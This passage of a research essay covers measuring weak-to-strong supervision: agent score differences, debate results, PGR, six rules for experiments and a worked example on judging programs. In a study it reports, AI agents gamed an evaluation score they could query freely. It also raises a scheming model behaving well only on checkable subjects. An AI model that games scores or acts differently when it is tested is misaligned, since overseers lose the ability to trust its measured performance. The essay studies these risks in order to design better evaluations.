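If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. A positive difference means that the honest agent scores higher, and zero means that both agents score the same.

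Earlier studies had mostly measured the judge's accuracy. Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the problem with this metric using a judge that believes whatever the agent says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time on a sample of school-level maths problems, so this judge would be more than 90 per cent accurate without any oversight. The agent score difference would be zero, because the judge would believe a lie just as readily.

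The researchers compared several methods on 100 of these problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They reported results with a squared-error version of the score, which has a maximum of 2. Debate, in which two agents argue for opposite answers, scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge with no help scored 1.24, and a judge given one agent's argument, a simplified form of RLHF, scored 1.23. When the judge could also question that agent, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, so the conversation seems to have made the judge much easier to mislead. This was a small demonstration with a single judge, and the agents lied only because the researchers told them to.

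Sudhir and colleagues treat the unaided judge as a model of supervised learning, where the agent scores higher by giving whichever answer the judge already favours. Training on weak labels has the same effect. If a supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 30 per cent, the agent score difference is log(0.3) − log(0.7), or about −0.85, so training on that label rewards the wrong answer. The average over all items can still be well above zero. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at the worst cases, because one rare action by a superhuman model could be catastrophic.

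A student can have a high PGR even when many of its labels reward wrong answers, as long as it doesn't learn to give those answers. The agent score difference measures the pressure that supervision puts on the student, while PGR measures how well the student performs under that pressure.

### Six rules for an experiment

Before training, researchers should write down the rule they want the student to learn and the wrong rule it is most likely to learn instead. The botanist who sorted by leaf colour scored 95 per cent on an ordinary test, so nobody would have looked for her mistake unless they already suspected leaf colour. The supervisor's errors on separate data are a good place to look for the likely wrong rule. Writing it down before training also stops researchers from choosing a convenient one after they have seen the results.

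Researchers then need enough conflict items to tell the two rules apart. With 400 of these items, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. They should report the result on these items separately, because a few conflict items in a large test barely affect overall accuracy. Osooli and colleagues likewise argue for looking beyond overall accuracy.

The weak labels should come in several versions with the same error rate but different kinds of error. Students recovered a lot from randomly flipped labels and very little from a supervisor they could easily copy, so one set of labels can make almost any method look good or bad. The test data should vary too, because Canavan and colleagues found that standard test sets can make a method look better than it is.

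An alignment metric needs baselines for the strong model before training, after training without a supervisor, and, where possible, after training on the supervisor's own true labels. In chess experiments, some student models solved fewer puzzles than they had before training, a decline that PGR could not show. The error-copying rate also needs a baseline, which the ceiling model provides.

Researchers should tune their methods on one set of true labels, score the final method once on another, and report how many versions they tried. In a study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents gamed a score they could request as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues now think the main bottleneck in this kind of research is designing evaluations, rather than proposing and testing ideas.

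The final check is to repeat the experiment on new datasets and new models. Some of the agents' tricks still worked on unfamiliar items, and one of their better methods made no clear difference to a production model. Wen and colleagues recommend using several subjects during the search and entirely new datasets afterwards. Radhakrishnan suggests using subjects that people can check and that are about as hard as the work they can't check. For example, designing secure cryptography might stand in for AI safety research, and developers could run the test on the model they plan to use. A scheming model might still recognise the checkable subject and behave well only there.

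Burns and colleagues proposed six principles of their own in an appendix to the original study. Researchers should:

- make experiments resemble the future problem and list the remaining differences
- list the assumptions behind their results
- test how the results change when those assumptions change
- avoid techniques that will probably stop working on superhuman models
- look for methods that are also useful today
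- update their experiments as they learn what future models will be like

The two sets partly overlap. Researchers can test assumptions by varying the label errors, and can keep the experiment up to date by repeating it on new models. But the appendix has no principle about how often researchers may consult the score. Burns and colleagues held back some tasks, which may have been enough for a human team. Such a principle matters more when agents can try methods around the clock.

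The principle about techniques that will stop working concerns the training method rather than the measurement, so none of the rules above cover it. Burns and colleagues distrust prompting with a few examples because it encourages a model to predict useful human text. They expect fine-tuning to encourage the model to output what it knows, regardless of how it represents that knowledge. The agents' label-correcting method starts by prompting the untrained model, so by this standard its PGR of 0.78 may not carry over to superhuman models.

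They also warn against giving too much weight to how useful a method is today. Getting GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision would be a practical milestone, but a method could achieve this by relying on something that won't be true of future models.

### An experiment reported in full

Suppose researchers want a model to judge short programs by the rule "approve programs that do what their instructions ask". The weak supervisor is a small model that tends to approve programs with neat comments, so the likely wrong rule is "approve programs with neat comments". The researchers compare naive finetuning with a new method and average each result over five seeds.

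| Measure | For comparison | Naive finetuning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 2,000 ordinary programs | Supervisor 70%, ceiling 90% | 78% | 84% |
| PGR, with 95% confidence interval | | 0.40 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.77) |
| Accuracy compared with the untrained model | Untrained model 74% | +4 points | +10 points |
| Accuracy compared with label-free training | Label-free training 80% | −2 points | +4 points |
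| Share of the supervisor's mistakes repeated | Ceiling 25% | 60% | 37% |
| New mistakes where the supervisor was right | Ceiling 4% | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy on 400 conflict programs | Ceiling 85%, guessing 50% | 31% | 34% |
| PGR with random label errors | | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| PGR with human labels | | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| PGR with new programs and a new student model | | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Versions tried on the tuning data | | 1 | 40 |

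The new method judges 120 more programs correctly than naive finetuning. It recovers 14 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, while naive finetuning recovers 8. The difference is too large to be noise in the test, and many papers would end their evaluation with this result.

Both students beat the untrained model, so the weak labels did not suppress what it could already do. But the naive student is less accurate than a model trained without a supervisor, so its PGR of 0.40 does not support using weak labels in this way. The new method beats the model trained without a supervisor by only 4 points. This difference is a better estimate of what the supervisor contributed than the 14-point gain used to calculate the method's PGR.

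The supervisor made 600 mistakes on the ordinary programs. The naive student repeated 360 of them, and the new method's student repeated 222. The ceiling model made 150 of the same mistakes without seeing any weak labels, so about 72 of the mistakes repeated under the new method may be due to copying, compared with 210 under naive finetuning. But the new method's student also made 18 more mistakes on programs that the supervisor had judged correctly.

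The conflict programs are either correct with messy comments or faulty with neat ones. Both students get about two thirds of them wrong, so they are still judging by the comments. The 3-point difference between them could easily be noise. The new method has corrected many of the supervisor's other mistakes but has barely reduced the one the researchers were most worried about. This doesn't show up in its PGR because few of the ordinary programs have misleading comments.

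Both methods come close to the ceiling when the labels are right 70 per cent of the time and the errors are random. Both do much worse with labels from people who are equally accurate, and the new method's lead shrinks to 0.05. The human labels are closer to the intended use, so the researchers shouldn't put the random-error result in their headline.

On new programs with a different student model, the new method's lead is 0.09, down from 0.30 in the main test. Some of that 0.30 must have depended on the particular data or model. The researchers scored the final test only once, so they didn't pick the PGR of 0.70 as the best of 40 test results. But they tuned the new method 40 times and didn't tune naive finetuning at all. They should give naive finetuning 40 attempts too before crediting the new method with the remaining lead.
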